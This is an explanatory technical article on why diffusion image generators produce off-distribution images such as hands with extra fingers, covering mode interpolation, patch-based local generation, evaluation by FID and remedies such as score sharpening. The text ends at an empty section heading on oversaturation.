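# Why image generators produce images unlike their training data, and whether latent constraints can prevent it

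## How image generators sample, and what counts as off-distribution

An image generator learns from a collection of images and then produces new images of the same general kind. Most current systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. In the theory behind them, the training images are independent draws from a probability distribution, called the data distribution, and training aims to produce outputs that follow the same distribution. Some outputs do not fit it, and researchers call these off-distribution samples or, in many papers, hallucinations.

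Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, built a small dataset that makes off-distribution images easy to spot. Every image is black and white, 64 pixels on a side, and has three columns. A triangle may appear only in the first column, a square only in the second and a pentagon only in the third, so no image contains the same shape twice. Each shape appears with probability one half. A diffusion model trained on these images produced some with two squares. The researchers also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, and some of the hands it generated had six to eight fingers.

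An image can also be wrong even when it resembles the training data. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on images of two to seven circles and then requested other numbers. When asked for zero circles, one model drew between one and three. A picture of three circles fits the training data and is wrong only because the request was for none.

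A generator computes each image from a vector of numbers called a latent. One natural way to prevent images unlike the training data is a latent constraint, which is any restriction on which latents the generator may use or reach. Whether this can work depends on how the generator turns a latent into an image.

### Diffusion step by step

A diffusion model combines two processes. One runs from image to noise and involves no learning. It takes an image x₀ and adds Gaussian noise in T small steps, often 1,000. A single formula gives the result after any number of steps, as Galerne (2026), in *Generative models for images VIII*, sets out:

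xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · z

Here z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each pixel value. The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last step, when almost none of the image remains.

The other process runs from noise back to an image, and the model learns this part. At each training step, a program picks an image and a noise level at random, draws random noise z, and mixes it with the image using the formula. The network takes the noisy image xₜ and the step number t and outputs ẑ, an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between z and ẑ.

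A network that predicts noise well at every noise level has also learned the score at every level. The score is the gradient of the log probability density, which points in the direction where a small change to the image raises its density fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an indication of how to nudge a sample toward more likely regions. Predicting the noise gives the score because, for noisy images at step t, the best possible guess ẑ equals the score multiplied by −√(1 − aₜ).

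Rearranging the first formula turns the same guess into a denoised estimate, the model's current prediction of the final clean image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ẑ) / √aₜ

In the ideal case, this estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have led to xₜ, weighted by how probable each one is. The estimate is sharp when the noise is light, because one candidate is much more probable than the rest, but blurry when the noise is heavy, because it averages many plausible candidates. This average may not be a possible image. For example, if the data consisted of only two equally common values, −1 and +1, a noisy value of 0 would give a denoised estimate of 0, which never occurs in the data.

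To make a new image, the sampler draws a Gaussian vector, the starting noise, and treats it as x at step T. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the sampler removes a small part of it and adds back a little fresh noise, until it reaches step zero. A deterministic version adds no fresh noise, so a given starting noise always leads to the same image. According to Galerne, this version takes around 50 steps instead of 1,000. In text-to-image systems the network also receives an encoding of the prompt, and the sampler usually exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, which is called guidance.

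Galerne names four sources of error in this procedure: the last noisy distribution is not exactly Gaussian, the network only approximates the score, the sampler takes finitely many steps, and the score can behave badly when almost no noise is left. A 2022 theorem by Valentin De Bortoli, which Galerne cites, bounds the distance between the generated distribution and the data distribution under suitable conditions. The bound goes to zero as these errors shrink. In principle, then, off-distribution images come from approximation error and not from diffusion itself.

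Fitting the training data perfectly would not be a good solution, because the training set is finite and a sufficiently powerful model with perfect optimisation would reproduce its images exactly (*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, 2025). Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, stress that a model that has fully memorised its training set generates copies instead of new images. They list limited capacity, the optimisation process and the network's architecture as proposed reasons why real models still produce new images, but consider it unclear how these interact.

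A generator therefore needs some error in its learned score to make anything new, but error can also carry it outside the data distribution. For this reason, two recent proposals change the score in opposite ways. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the score smoother to keep samples from collapsing onto training images. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) make it less smooth in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, to reduce the number of off-distribution samples.

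### VAEs, GANs and latent diffusion

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder network turns an image into a probability distribution over short vectors, and a decoder network turns a vector back into pixels. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2024) derives the training objective, which has two terms. One rewards the decoder for giving the original image a high likelihood, and the other penalises the encoder when its distribution departs from a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian. To generate an image, one draws a vector from the prior and decodes it.

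A generative adversarial network (GAN) also pairs two networks, but in its basic form it has no encoder. The generator turns a random Gaussian vector into an image in a single pass. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. Generation needs only the generator. Researchers have no practical way to compute how probable a given image is under a GAN, so they can't use some of the tests they apply to other models.

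Latent diffusion combines an autoencoder with a diffusion model. Galerne describes its training in two stages. First, an encoder and a decoder learn to compress images and restore them. Then a diffusion model learns the distribution of the compressed images. To generate an image, the diffusion model turns noise into a compressed image, and the decoder turns that into pixels. Stable Diffusion, first released publicly in August 2022, works this way.

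VA-VAE, one of the autoencoders tested in *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026), represents a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels as a 16 by 16 grid with 32 numbers at each position. This reduces the image from 196,608 numbers to 8,192, but it introduces a new source of error, since the decoder may receive latents unlike those it was trained on.

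The word "latent" therefore covers vectors of quite different kinds, and a constraint that suits one kind may be wrong for another.

| Kind of latent | Origin | Distribution | Route to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | A random draw | Standard Gaussian | Many denoising steps, then a decoder in latent diffusion |
| GAN code | A random draw, usually of a few hundred numbers | Usually standard Gaussian | One pass through the generator |
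| Autoencoder latent | An encoder, or a diffusion model that imitates the encoder's outputs | Whatever the encoder has learned | One pass through the decoder |

Latent diffusion involves both starting noise and an autoencoder latent, which often have the same shape and are easy to confuse. Meral and colleagues found that the 32-number vectors produced by the VA-VAE encoder have an average length of 19.85, compared with 5.61 for standard Gaussian vectors of the same size. The usual rescaling before diffusion training reduces the encoder vectors' average length to 5.38. A rule that fixes the length of a latent is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which latent it applies to and at what scale.

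### The support and its threshold

To say that an image lies outside the data distribution, one needs a boundary. Aithal and colleagues write q(x) for the probability density of the data at the image x, and define the off-distribution set as

{x : q(x) < ε}

where ε is a vanishingly small number. All other images form the support. The threshold is there because many distributions never reach zero density. A Gaussian gives some density to every point, however remote, so without ε nothing could ever count as off-distribution. In their one-dimensional experiments, where the data form separate clusters called modes, the researchers counted a sample as off-distribution if it lay more than six standard deviations from a mode.

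Bhosale and colleagues use nearly the same definition but divide the support in two. A generated image within a small distance δ of a training image counts as memorised. Any other image in the support counts as generalised, meaning it is new and valid. This distinction matters when judging remedies, because a method can reduce the share of off-distribution images just by making the generator copy its training set.

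Nobody knows q for photographs, and it may not exist as an ordinary density in pixel space. For example, an image of a single white circle on a black canvas of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixel values, but the circle's radius and the two coordinates of its centre determine all of them. The set of all such images is therefore a three-dimensional surface in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Real photographs have many more degrees of freedom, but researchers commonly assume that they too lie near a thin, low-dimensional region, called the data manifold. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, assume a collection of separate surfaces of this kind. A surface without thickness has no ordinary density in pixel space, so Bhosale and colleagues speak of an "effective" density in such cases.

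In practice, experimenters replace the threshold with a test they can carry out. A program can count the shapes in images of triangles, squares and pentagons, while people inspect the images of hands. Bhosale and colleagues report that checking a hundred images takes about 2.5 seconds by rule and about 12 minutes when people annotate hands. Sobieski and colleagues observe that structural hallucinations, such as six-fingered hands and misaligned eyes, have no formal definition, so identifying them depends on human perception. Figures for how often a generator gets hands wrong are therefore counts of human judgements, and any disagreement among the judges affects them.

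### Rare, novel and impossible images

An image can look out of place because it is rare, novel, or impossible. A rare image has low density, but still above ε. A novel image is absent from the training set, whatever its density. An impossible image is one that the process behind the data could never have produced.

A good generator normally produces images that are not in its training data. Bhosale and colleagues made a dataset of 190,000 chess images, a domain with at least 10⁴⁴ valid configurations. Nearly every valid configuration is missing from the training set, so a configuration's absence from it doesn't indicate a defect. Novelty is harder to establish for natural images. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) reports a search of training captions for the words "cow" and "candlestick", taken from a test prompt about a cow jumping over a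 candlestick. Two captions matched, and neither described that scene.

The definition by density does not distinguish new combinations that experimenters want from images that they consider errors. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) describes a model trained on pictures of circles with eight possible combinations of background (light or dark), colour (blue or red) and size (large or small). The model trained on 50,000 images from each of four combinations and then drew the other four correctly on request. If q is the distribution that produced the training images, the new combinations have practically zero density under it, so they are off-distribution, as is the image with two squares. Yet the researchers count the new combinations as a success, and most people would agree, because the experimenters held them back to see whether the model could work them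 out. The image with two squares counts as an error because it breaks a rule that the experimenters built into the data and wanted the model to follow.

An astronaut on a horse is harder to classify. The scene is physically and anatomically possible, but whether it is rare or off-distribution depends on the population that q describes. A claim that an image is off-distribution is therefore incomplete unless it names the distribution. The astronaut scene has a density of effectively zero among family snapshots, but its density is probably well above any sensible threshold among all captioned images on the web, which include film stills, illustrations and montages. The scene also became a stock demonstration for text-to-image systems in 2022, so collections gathered since then probably contain many examples. Extra fingers are ambiguous in the same way. Some people have six fingers on one hand,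 so a picture of such a hand is rare with respect to the human population but off-distribution with respect to a dataset in which every hand has five.

### The typical shell

Density is misleading in another way when vectors have many coordinates, as starting noise always does. The starting noise for a 64-by-64 black-and-white image has 4,096 coordinates, each drawn from a standard Gaussian. Its squared length is the sum of the squares of its coordinates. Each square averages 1, so the sum is close to 4,096 and the length is close to 64.

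The length also varies little. For a standard Gaussian vector of d dimensions, Meral and colleagues give the mean length as approximately √(d − ½), while the mean squared length is exactly d. The variance of the length is d minus the square of the mean length, or about ½ whatever the dimension. With d = 4,096, the mean length is 63.996 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so about 99.7% of draws have a length between 61.9 and 66.1, a thin layer called the typical shell.

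The density, however, is highest at the zero vector, where it is about 10⁸⁸⁹ times the density at a length of 64. Even so, fewer than one draw in a hundred million has a length below 60, because there is much less volume at smaller radii. The volume of a thin layer at radius r is proportional to r⁴⁰⁹⁵. Moving from radius 64 to radius 32 multiplies the density by about 10⁶⁶⁷ but divides the volume by about 10¹²³³, so far fewer draws land near radius 32.

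So the point of highest density is not a typical sample. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample resembles it because every sample contains the usual amount of noise. They suspect that trained generators behave similarly. In earlier work, a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but researchers never saw the model generate one.

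Attempts to constrain a generator by density can therefore fail in two ways. Pulling the starting noise toward zero raises its density but moves it away from the only region the network was trained on. A threshold that rejects low-density images will still accept images with abnormally high density, such as the black one.

### Three meanings of "in bounds"

Much of the disagreement over remedies arises because "in bounds" can mean three things. An image may resemble the training data, which is the sense the support is meant to capture. It may obey a stated rule, such as five fingers to a hand or a valid arrangement of chess pieces. Or it may match what the user asked for.

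An image can satisfy one of these and fail another. Photographs on the web often carry watermarks, so a generated photograph with a watermark resembles the data but breaks a rule against watermarks. An all-black frame doesn't break a rule about the number of fingers, but it doesn't look like any hand in the dataset.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older system, images can resemble the training data without following the prompt. Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, compared prompts such as "astronaut riding horse" with their reversals, such as "horse riding astronaut". They collected 769 combinations of subject, verb and object, estimated how often each occurred in the training captions, and had five people rate how well each generated image matched its prompt. Among combinations whose reversal never occurred in the captions, a tenfold increase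 in frequency went with a rise of 0.31 in the rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. For combinations that never occurred themselves, raters seldom judged the image to match. If the prompt is "horse riding astronaut" and the image shows an ordinary rider on an ordinary horse, the image meets the first two standards but fails the third because it doesn't match the prompt. Forcing the output closer to the training data would not correct this error and could make it worse.

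A model can also produce an image that is unlike its training data but matches the request. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels and requested larger ones. They trained their standard design three times from different random starting points, and at a radius of 24 pixels all three models still drew the right circle at least half the time. From 27 pixels upward, all three failed. Over all the radii outside the training range, including small ones, the standard design was right 51.5% of the time, while one version that worked on compressed images, as latent diffusion does, was right only 7.1% of the time. Such requests are also difficult for large systems. Of eight pre-trained text-to-image models in the same study, none followed the requested size, and the best produced the requested number of objects 58% of the time.

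### What FID measures

The most common measure of image generators, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), bears only on the first of these meanings. To compute it, one passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception, a network built to classify photographs, and records its internal features. Each set of features has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and the FID is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

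where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value is better, and zero means that the two sets agree in mean and covariance.

FID scores a set of images and can't evaluate a single one. If a few images in a hundred have an extra finger, the averages may hardly change. A generator that copied its training images would get an excellent score if those same images were the reference. The features are also meant for natural photographs, and Aithal and colleagues replaced Inception with a small digit classifier when they worked with handwritten numerals.

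Sampling settings also affect FID. One model that Meral and colleagues tested had an FID of 70.44 with 20 sampling steps and 27.26 with 500, so values from different papers are comparable only when the settings match. Sethi and colleagues object that FID doesn't show which visual skills a model lacks or how it fails, so they measured each property directly in the generated image. For example, they calculated a circle's radius from its area and counted objects as connected regions of pixels.

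## Hands with extra fingers: samples that fall between the modes of the data

A diffusion model trained only on pictures of five-fingered hands sometimes produces a hand with seven fingers. Aithal and colleagues proposed an explanation that several later papers build on. In their account, the training data form separate clusters, or modes, and the model sometimes produces a sample between two neighbouring modes, where the data have practically no probability. They call this mode interpolation.

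### Three clusters on a line

The clearest case uses single numbers in place of images. The researchers drew 50,000 training values from three narrow Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and trained a diffusion model on them with 1,000 noise steps. The midpoint between the first two modes, 1.5, is ten standard deviations from each, and the density there is less than 10⁻²¹ times its peak. On average, 100 million draws from the true distribution would include fewer than one value at least six standard deviations from its mode. The researchers drew 100 million values from the trained model, and some fell in the gaps between the modes, with fewer farther from a mode.

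The cause is an error in the learned score. In the early, noisy steps, the denoised estimate can sit between two modes without harm, because it averages over several candidates. In the last steps, the sample has to move to one of them. At that point, a value just below 1.5 almost certainly came from the mode at 1, and a value just above 1.5 from the mode at 2. The true score for this mixture flips from about −190 to about +190 within an interval only 0.023 wide, so it pushes nearly every value strongly toward one mode or the other.

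Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, and this one learned a much gentler slope in place of the jump. The difference was greatest in the last 20 or so steps. The smoother score pushes a value near the midpoint only weakly, so sampling can end before the value reaches a mode. To check this, the researchers replaced the network with the true score, which they could calculate exactly for a mixture of Gaussians, and saw no interpolated values.

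The model interpolated less often when it had more training data, when it used more sampling steps, and when the modes were farther apart. When the researchers moved the third mode from 3 to 4, far fewer values fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. They found the same pattern in two dimensions, using 25 Gaussians in a square grid and 100,000 training points. Stray samples lay between adjacent modes but not across the diagonals. When the researchers rotated the grid into a diamond, the stray samples followed the rotated edges.

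### From numbers to hands

The evidence is less direct for images. About 5% of the images from the model trained on triangles, squares and pentagons contained the same shape twice. Interpolation between pixel values can't account for them, because averaging an image with a square near the top and one with a square near the bottom would produce two grey squares, and the generated squares are white. Aithal and colleagues therefore argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation of the image. They used t-SNE, a standard visualisation method, to map the activations of the network's narrowest layer in two dimensions. On the map, the images with two squares lay between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom. This fits the hypothesis, but t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully, so the map is only weak evidence for it.

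The 5,000 photographs in the hands experiment came from a collection covering 190 people, who had opened and closed their fingers for the camera. The model trained on them drew some hands with missing fingers and some with extra ones. This result weakens one common explanation, that generators draw hands badly because hands in web photographs are small and often partly hidden behind objects, since every hand in this training set was large and in full view. The result does not rule out that generators struggle with hands simply because hands are complicated. The researchers also did not show that a six-fingered hand lies between two five-fingered ones in any space, but argued it by analogy with the two squares.

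Hands also differ from the simple cases in that taking more sampling steps improves their appearance more reliably than it corrects the number of fingers. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models on shapes, rendered household objects and 5,050 photographs of hands, and checked the results with automatic counters. For shapes, going from 25 to 100 steps with a fast deterministic sampler lowered the share of images with a wrong count from 3.47% to 2.32%, as the one-dimensional experiment would suggest. For hands, the same change raised the share with a wrong number of fingers from 12.95% to 14.55%, while the share of blurred and malformed hands fell from 18.06% to 10.63%. The slow sampler, which takes 1,000 steps and adds fresh noise at each, did best on both measures, but 10.75% of its hands still had the wrong number of fingers.

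The same study confirms that FID is a poor guide to this error. Across sampler settings, FID closely tracked the share of malformed hands, but it correlated only weakly with finger counts, and the direction of that correlation differed between datasets.

### Unstable estimates as a warning sign

If a sample passes through a region where the score changes steeply, its denoised estimate should swing between candidates late in the process. Aithal and colleagues turned this into a test. They record the denoised estimate x̂₀ at each step t in a window from T₁ to T₂ and compute its variance:

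V = (1 / |T₂ − T₁|) · Σₜ (x̂₀⁽ᵗ⁾ − m)²

Here m is the mean of the estimates over the window. For data with several coordinates, V is the average of the coordinates' variances. A sample whose V exceeds a chosen threshold counts as off-distribution. The test needs no second network or extra training, because the sampler already computes x̂₀.

On the three-mode data, the test removed 95% of the bad samples and kept 98% of the good ones. The figures were 96% and 95% on the two-dimensional grid, and 95% and 95% on the shapes. For hands, the researchers labelled 128 generated images, 88 with five fingers and 40 with some other number. The test removed 80% of the bad hands and kept 81% of the good ones. At those rates, about 71 good hands and 8 bad ones would remain from the 128 images. The share of bad hands would fall from 31% to about 10%, but the test would also remove about 17 good hands.

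The window has to suit the data. The last 15 steps worked for the one-dimensional values, but for shapes the researchers used steps 850 to 700 out of 1,000, when a good image is already settling and a bad one is still changing. They name the choice of window as the method's main limitation. The 80% detection rate is a rough estimate, because with only 40 bad hands, each one moves it by 2.5 percentage points. *When to Lock Attention* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has since used the same variance in video editing to control how strongly the sampler preserves the original background.

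### Training against smooth scores

A detector discards bad images after the model has made them. Bhosale and colleagues instead try to stop the model from learning a score that is too smooth. They first tested the link between smoothness and errors on three Gaussians centred at 1, 1.5 and 2. Penalising large network weights made the learned score smoother, and more samples fell between the modes. Shrinking the training set had the same two effects. In images of hands, error in the score accounted for a moderate part of the variation in the number of bad images (R² = 0.44).

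They also offer a mathematical argument. Let x be a point outside the support, at distance δ from the nearest point of the support, y. Let S be an upper limit on the length of the learned score vector in that neighbourhood, and L an upper limit on how fast the score changes per unit of distance, known as its Lipschitz constant. The score is the slope of the log density. On the straight path from y to x, the log density therefore can't fall by more than Sδ + Lδ²/2. If C is the smallest density the model gives to any point of the support, it follows that

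p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

The model must therefore give some probability to points just outside the data. The required amount falls with distance, which agrees with the effect of moving a mode from 3 to 4. The paper concludes that a small L, meaning a smooth score, forces the model to place probability outside the support.

That conclusion is stronger than the inequality allows. S already limits the score along the whole path, so the log density can't fall by more than Sδ, and the term with L is unnecessary. L would matter if S limited the score only on the support. Even then, the formula gives only a lower bound, and raising L lowers that bound without forcing the model's actual density down. The case for smoothness as the cause therefore rests on the experiments.

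The remedy is an extra term in the training objective. Let J be the Jacobian of the score, the matrix that records how each component of the score responds to a small change in each pixel value. The extra term is the average of

1 / (‖J‖² + c)

where c is a small positive constant. The term is large when the score barely responds to changes, so training pushes the model toward a sharper score. Its weight is ρ/√(1 − aₜ), which grows as the noise disappears, because the errors arise late in sampling. A very large ρ drowns out the ordinary training objective, and errors increase again.

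For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, J has about 2.4 billion entries, too many to compute at every training step, so Bhosale and colleagues use a substitute. Their model also predicts a variance σ² for each pixel at each denoising step, and they treat −1/σ² as the diagonal of J and ignore the other entries. In effect, the term for images rewards small predicted variances. A smaller variance also means that the sampler adds less fresh noise, and part of the benefit may come from this reduction in noise. But their estimate of the score error on hands did fall, from 21.92 to 15.49.

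They tested the method on several datasets, including two they built so that a program could check every image. One shows four playing cards in a two-by-two grid. A card is invalid if, for example, the number of symbols doesn't match its value. The other shows chessboards, which are invalid if the program can't read them or they break rules such as one king per side and at most eight pawns. Three people judged the images of hands. The table gives the percentage of invalid images for diffusion on pixels and for latent diffusion, each with and without the extra term.

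| Data | Pixels | Pixels, extra term | Latent | Latent, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23.33 | 5.15 | 19.66 | 16.54 |
| Playing cards | 22.41 | 2.33 | 17.60 | 7.60 |
| Shapes | 29.50 | 3.00 | 7.17 | 4.67 |
| Chessboards | 71.00 | 56.01 | 11.66 | 9.28 |

The extra term lowered the error rate in every row, but by very different amounts. It cut the pixel model's invalid cards by about nine tenths but its invalid chessboards by only a fifth. A card's validity depends on a few symbols close together, whereas two kings at opposite ends of a chessboard can make it invalid.

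The size of the improvement on hands is uncertain. In a second table in the paper, the pixel model's baseline on the same dataset is 11.00%, less than half of the 23.33% in the first. The rates with the extra term are nearly the same in both tables, at 5.01% and 5.15%. The method therefore removed about half of the bad hands or more than three quarters of them, depending on the baseline. Differences in counting can change such rates a lot. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, between 13% and 31% of the hands failed in some way, depending on the sampler, with the same model and training data.

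### Does a latent space help?

In each row of the table, the latent model without the extra term made fewer errors than the pixel model. The gap is largest for chessboards, where 71% of the pixel model's images were invalid, compared with 11.66% of the latent model's. This suggests, but does not establish, that generating in a compressed space keeps samples closer to the data, possibly because the decoder has learned to produce only plausible images.

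The comparison supports this only weakly. The pixel model generated poor chessboards in general, with an FID of 191.68 against 29.15 for the latent model, so many of its boards may have failed because they were hard to read. The two models also came from different code bases and used different networks, and no experiment changed only the space.

For hands, the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Each rate comes from 600 images, so a difference of 3.67 percentage points is about one and a half standard errors. It is also much smaller than the difference between the paper's two baselines. If the pixel model's true rate was 11.00%, it did better than the latent model. Sethi and colleagues also found that a latent version did far worse than their standard pixel model at drawing circles of unfamiliar sizes. A compressed space may help images resemble the training data but make it harder to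 meet requests that go beyond it.

### The rival explanation: local patches

A generated hand with six fingers often looks sharp and well lit, and each finger may be plausible, with only the number of fingers wrong. That pattern suggests a different cause. The network may get every small region right without coordinating distant regions.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked this idea into a theory that predicts individual images. They start from the score that a perfect learner would acquire from a finite training set of images x₁, x₂ and so on:

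score(x) = (1 / (1 − aₜ)) · Σᵢ wᵢ · (√aₜ · xᵢ − x)

The weight wᵢ is the probability that the noisy image x came from training image xᵢ. Each term pulls x toward one training image, and the pull strengthens as x gets closer because wᵢ rises. One image's weight soon dominates, and sampling ends with an exact copy of that image.

Convolutional networks can't learn this score perfectly, because each output value depends only on a limited neighbourhood of the input and the network applies the same rule at every position. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible score under these restrictions. It has the same form, but the weights now belong to patches. Each pixel moves toward the centres of training patches that resemble its surroundings, and different parts of the picture can draw on patches from different training images. The resulting mosaic is consistent in every small neighbourhood but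 may not be consistent as a whole.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and neighbourhoods of three by three pixels. A perfect learner would reproduce only those two images. The local version produces a huge number of black and white patterns in which every pixel matches the majority colour of its neighbourhood.

To compare the theory with real networks, the researchers measured how large the neighbourhoods were at each stage of sampling, then gave the formula and the trained network the same starting noise. On four sets of small images, the formula's output closely matched the network's, with a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matching type of network on each set. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, and when the training data was pictures of clothing, both produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves.

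In the theory, these errors arise late in sampling, when the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide. One area of the picture turns into a trouser leg regardless of what is happening farther away, so nothing determines the total number of legs. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on the same mosaic account.

Most modern generators, including the one that Aithal and colleagues trained on hands, also contain attention layers, which let every part of an image influence every other part. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with one such network and found a looser match, with a median r² of about 0.77, compared with about 0.48 for a perfect learner, which only copies training images. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic that the formula predicted into a coherent object.

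### Garbled text and missing coordination

Attention makes coordination possible, but a network may still not learn it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, studied this with images of text, where generators often draw correct letters in meaningless order. In one of their datasets, each image contains four handwritten digits in a square, and the top two digits add up to the same number as the bottom two. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 obey this rule. They held back 200 of these and trained on the rest.

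They tried two kinds of network that can relate distant parts of an image: a U-Net, which is a convolutional design with some attention, and a transformer, which relies on attention throughout. By the end of training, 20.6% of the U-Net's images and about 90% of the transformer's obeyed the rule. Almost all of those images showed combinations from the training set, and fewer than 0.5% of the images showed a valid combination that was new. Four random digits would form one of the held-back combinations about 2% of the time, so neither network had learned to add.

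To see how local the networks were, the researchers measured how strongly the output in one digit's region depends on each input pixel. They squared these dependences and calculated the share that comes from the same region. A share of 1 means the rest of the image has no influence. The U-Net's share stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's share was also high at first but fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps. Its accuracy rose over the same period because it was memorising the training images.

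Lu and colleagues trace the bias to the statistics of such rules. Knowing one digit gives little or no information about any other single digit, because the rule is visible only in all four together. Early in training, then, a network improves most by learning each digit separately. The researchers proved a version of this for a small two-layer network and a parity rule, in which every pair of symbols is exactly independent. The proof doesn't cover fingers, because the position of one finger gives a good deal of information about the position of the next. But networks trained on 1,000 real English words or 1,000 Chinese characters, whose parts are not independent either, went through the same early phase of producing locally correct nonsense.

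Both explanations imply that the learned score differs from the true one, so the fact that the true score removes the errors does not favor either one. But in the experiment with three modes on a line, each sample is one number and has no patches, so only interpolation can explain the stray values. The patch account is consistent with a crisp sixth finger, and it is the simpler explanation for two white squares because each area produces a square independently, with no need to suppose a midpoint in some internal space.

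An experiment by Fu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a model to generate each hand together with its silhouette, a simple picture of the hand's overall shape. With one common sampler setting, the share of hands with a wrong finger count fell from 15.99% to 9.66%, but FID worsened from 23.42 to 32.07. The ordinary model seems to have lacked information about overall structure, though the silhouettes also gave the new model other kinds of extra information.

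The results of Bhosale and colleagues are harder to explain with the patch account. Their extra term sharpens only the score's response to a pixel's own value and does not directly connect distant regions, yet it reduced errors in fingers and cards. Both causes probably contribute to errors in hands, but no experiment so far has measured how much each matters.

### Novelty and memorisation

The smoothing that puts a sample between two modes also lets a model produce anything new. In the one-dimensional experiment, a model that learned the training set perfectly would place a separate spike on each of the 50,000 values. The right amount of smoothing merges the spikes into three bell curves, and too much also puts probability in the gaps between them. Near the centre of a mode, neighbouring training values are about 0.00001 apart, while the modes are 1 apart, so a wide range of smoothing would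 merge the spikes and still leave the gaps empty.

Images have no such margin. Two photographs of five-fingered hands in different poses can differ in more pixels than a five-fingered hand and a six-fingered hand in the same pose, so smoothing wide enough to connect the first pair may also take in the six-fingered hand. A sharper score would remove errors if it were closer to the true distribution, but it would produce copies if it were closer to the training set, and the extra term of Bhosale and colleagues cannot distinguish the two. The same applies to similar proposals, such as *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025), which uses the score's second derivatives to find the regions between modes. Some interpolation is also useful. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites earlier work in which interpolation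 produced attributes that people wanted and the training data lacked.

A program can check directly whether a generated chessboard is valid and whether it occurred in training. Bhosale and colleagues generated 190,000 boards with each of three pixel models and counted those that were both valid and new. The basic model produced 60,842, a version that also learned the variances produced 69,950, and a version that added the extra term as well produced 77,421. The sharper score increased valid new boards by 27% over the basic model, though learning the variances accounts for more than half of that gain. This suggests that the method did not reduce errors merely by copying training boards.

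The test for copying is lenient, however. A board counts as memorised only if it matches a training board exactly, so a copy with one pawn moved counts as new. Because the training set contains so few of the valid configurations, exact matches are rare unless a model copies perfectly. The same paper's definition allows for near copies within a distance δ, and a count that included them would be more informative. Chess also suits mosaics unusually well, since many rearrangements of pieces remain legal. In Lu and colleagues' digit experiment, nearly every rearrangement breaks the rule, and networks went from making errors to memorising, with almost no samples that were both valid and new.

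### How often current models get hands wrong

All of these rates come from small models that researchers trained for the purpose. For text-to-image systems, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent figures in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*. They had a language model write prompts for pictures of people, including hand gestures, people holding objects and full-body poses, and kept 500 after removing the ambiguous ones. Gemini 3 Pro found at least one anatomical error in 41.7% of the images from FLUX.1-dev, an open model from 2024, and in 87.3% of those from SDXL, an open model from 2023. These rates cover the whole body, and the prompts concentrate on difficult cases. Gemini's judgments matched people's 82% of the time.

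Li and colleagues also lowered the error rates through further training. They took generated images that people had checked, damaged the anatomy in one region of each, and trained the models to prefer the undamaged version. The error rate fell to 28.9% for FLUX.1-dev and 76.4% for SDXL. This method trains the models to meet a stated standard of anatomy rather than to stay close to the original training data, and it leaves the sampling procedure unchanged.

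*ArtifactLens* (2026) compares the labels in five collections of flawed images, and hand errors are still the most common label in all five. In one collection, 63.0% of images have a label for abnormal hands, while the next most common label, for feet, applies to 8.0%.

Newer commercial systems still make related mistakes. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (August 2026), Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2 were among the best models, and they lost points mainly for drawing the right kind of object but the wrong number of them. Garbled text and distorted geometry were the most common unrequested errors in every model tested. Those categories do not separate hands from other objects, and the rates from Li and colleagues describe older open models, so neither study shows how often a 2026 commercial model draws a hand with the wrong number of fingers.

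## Oversaturated images at high guidance scales

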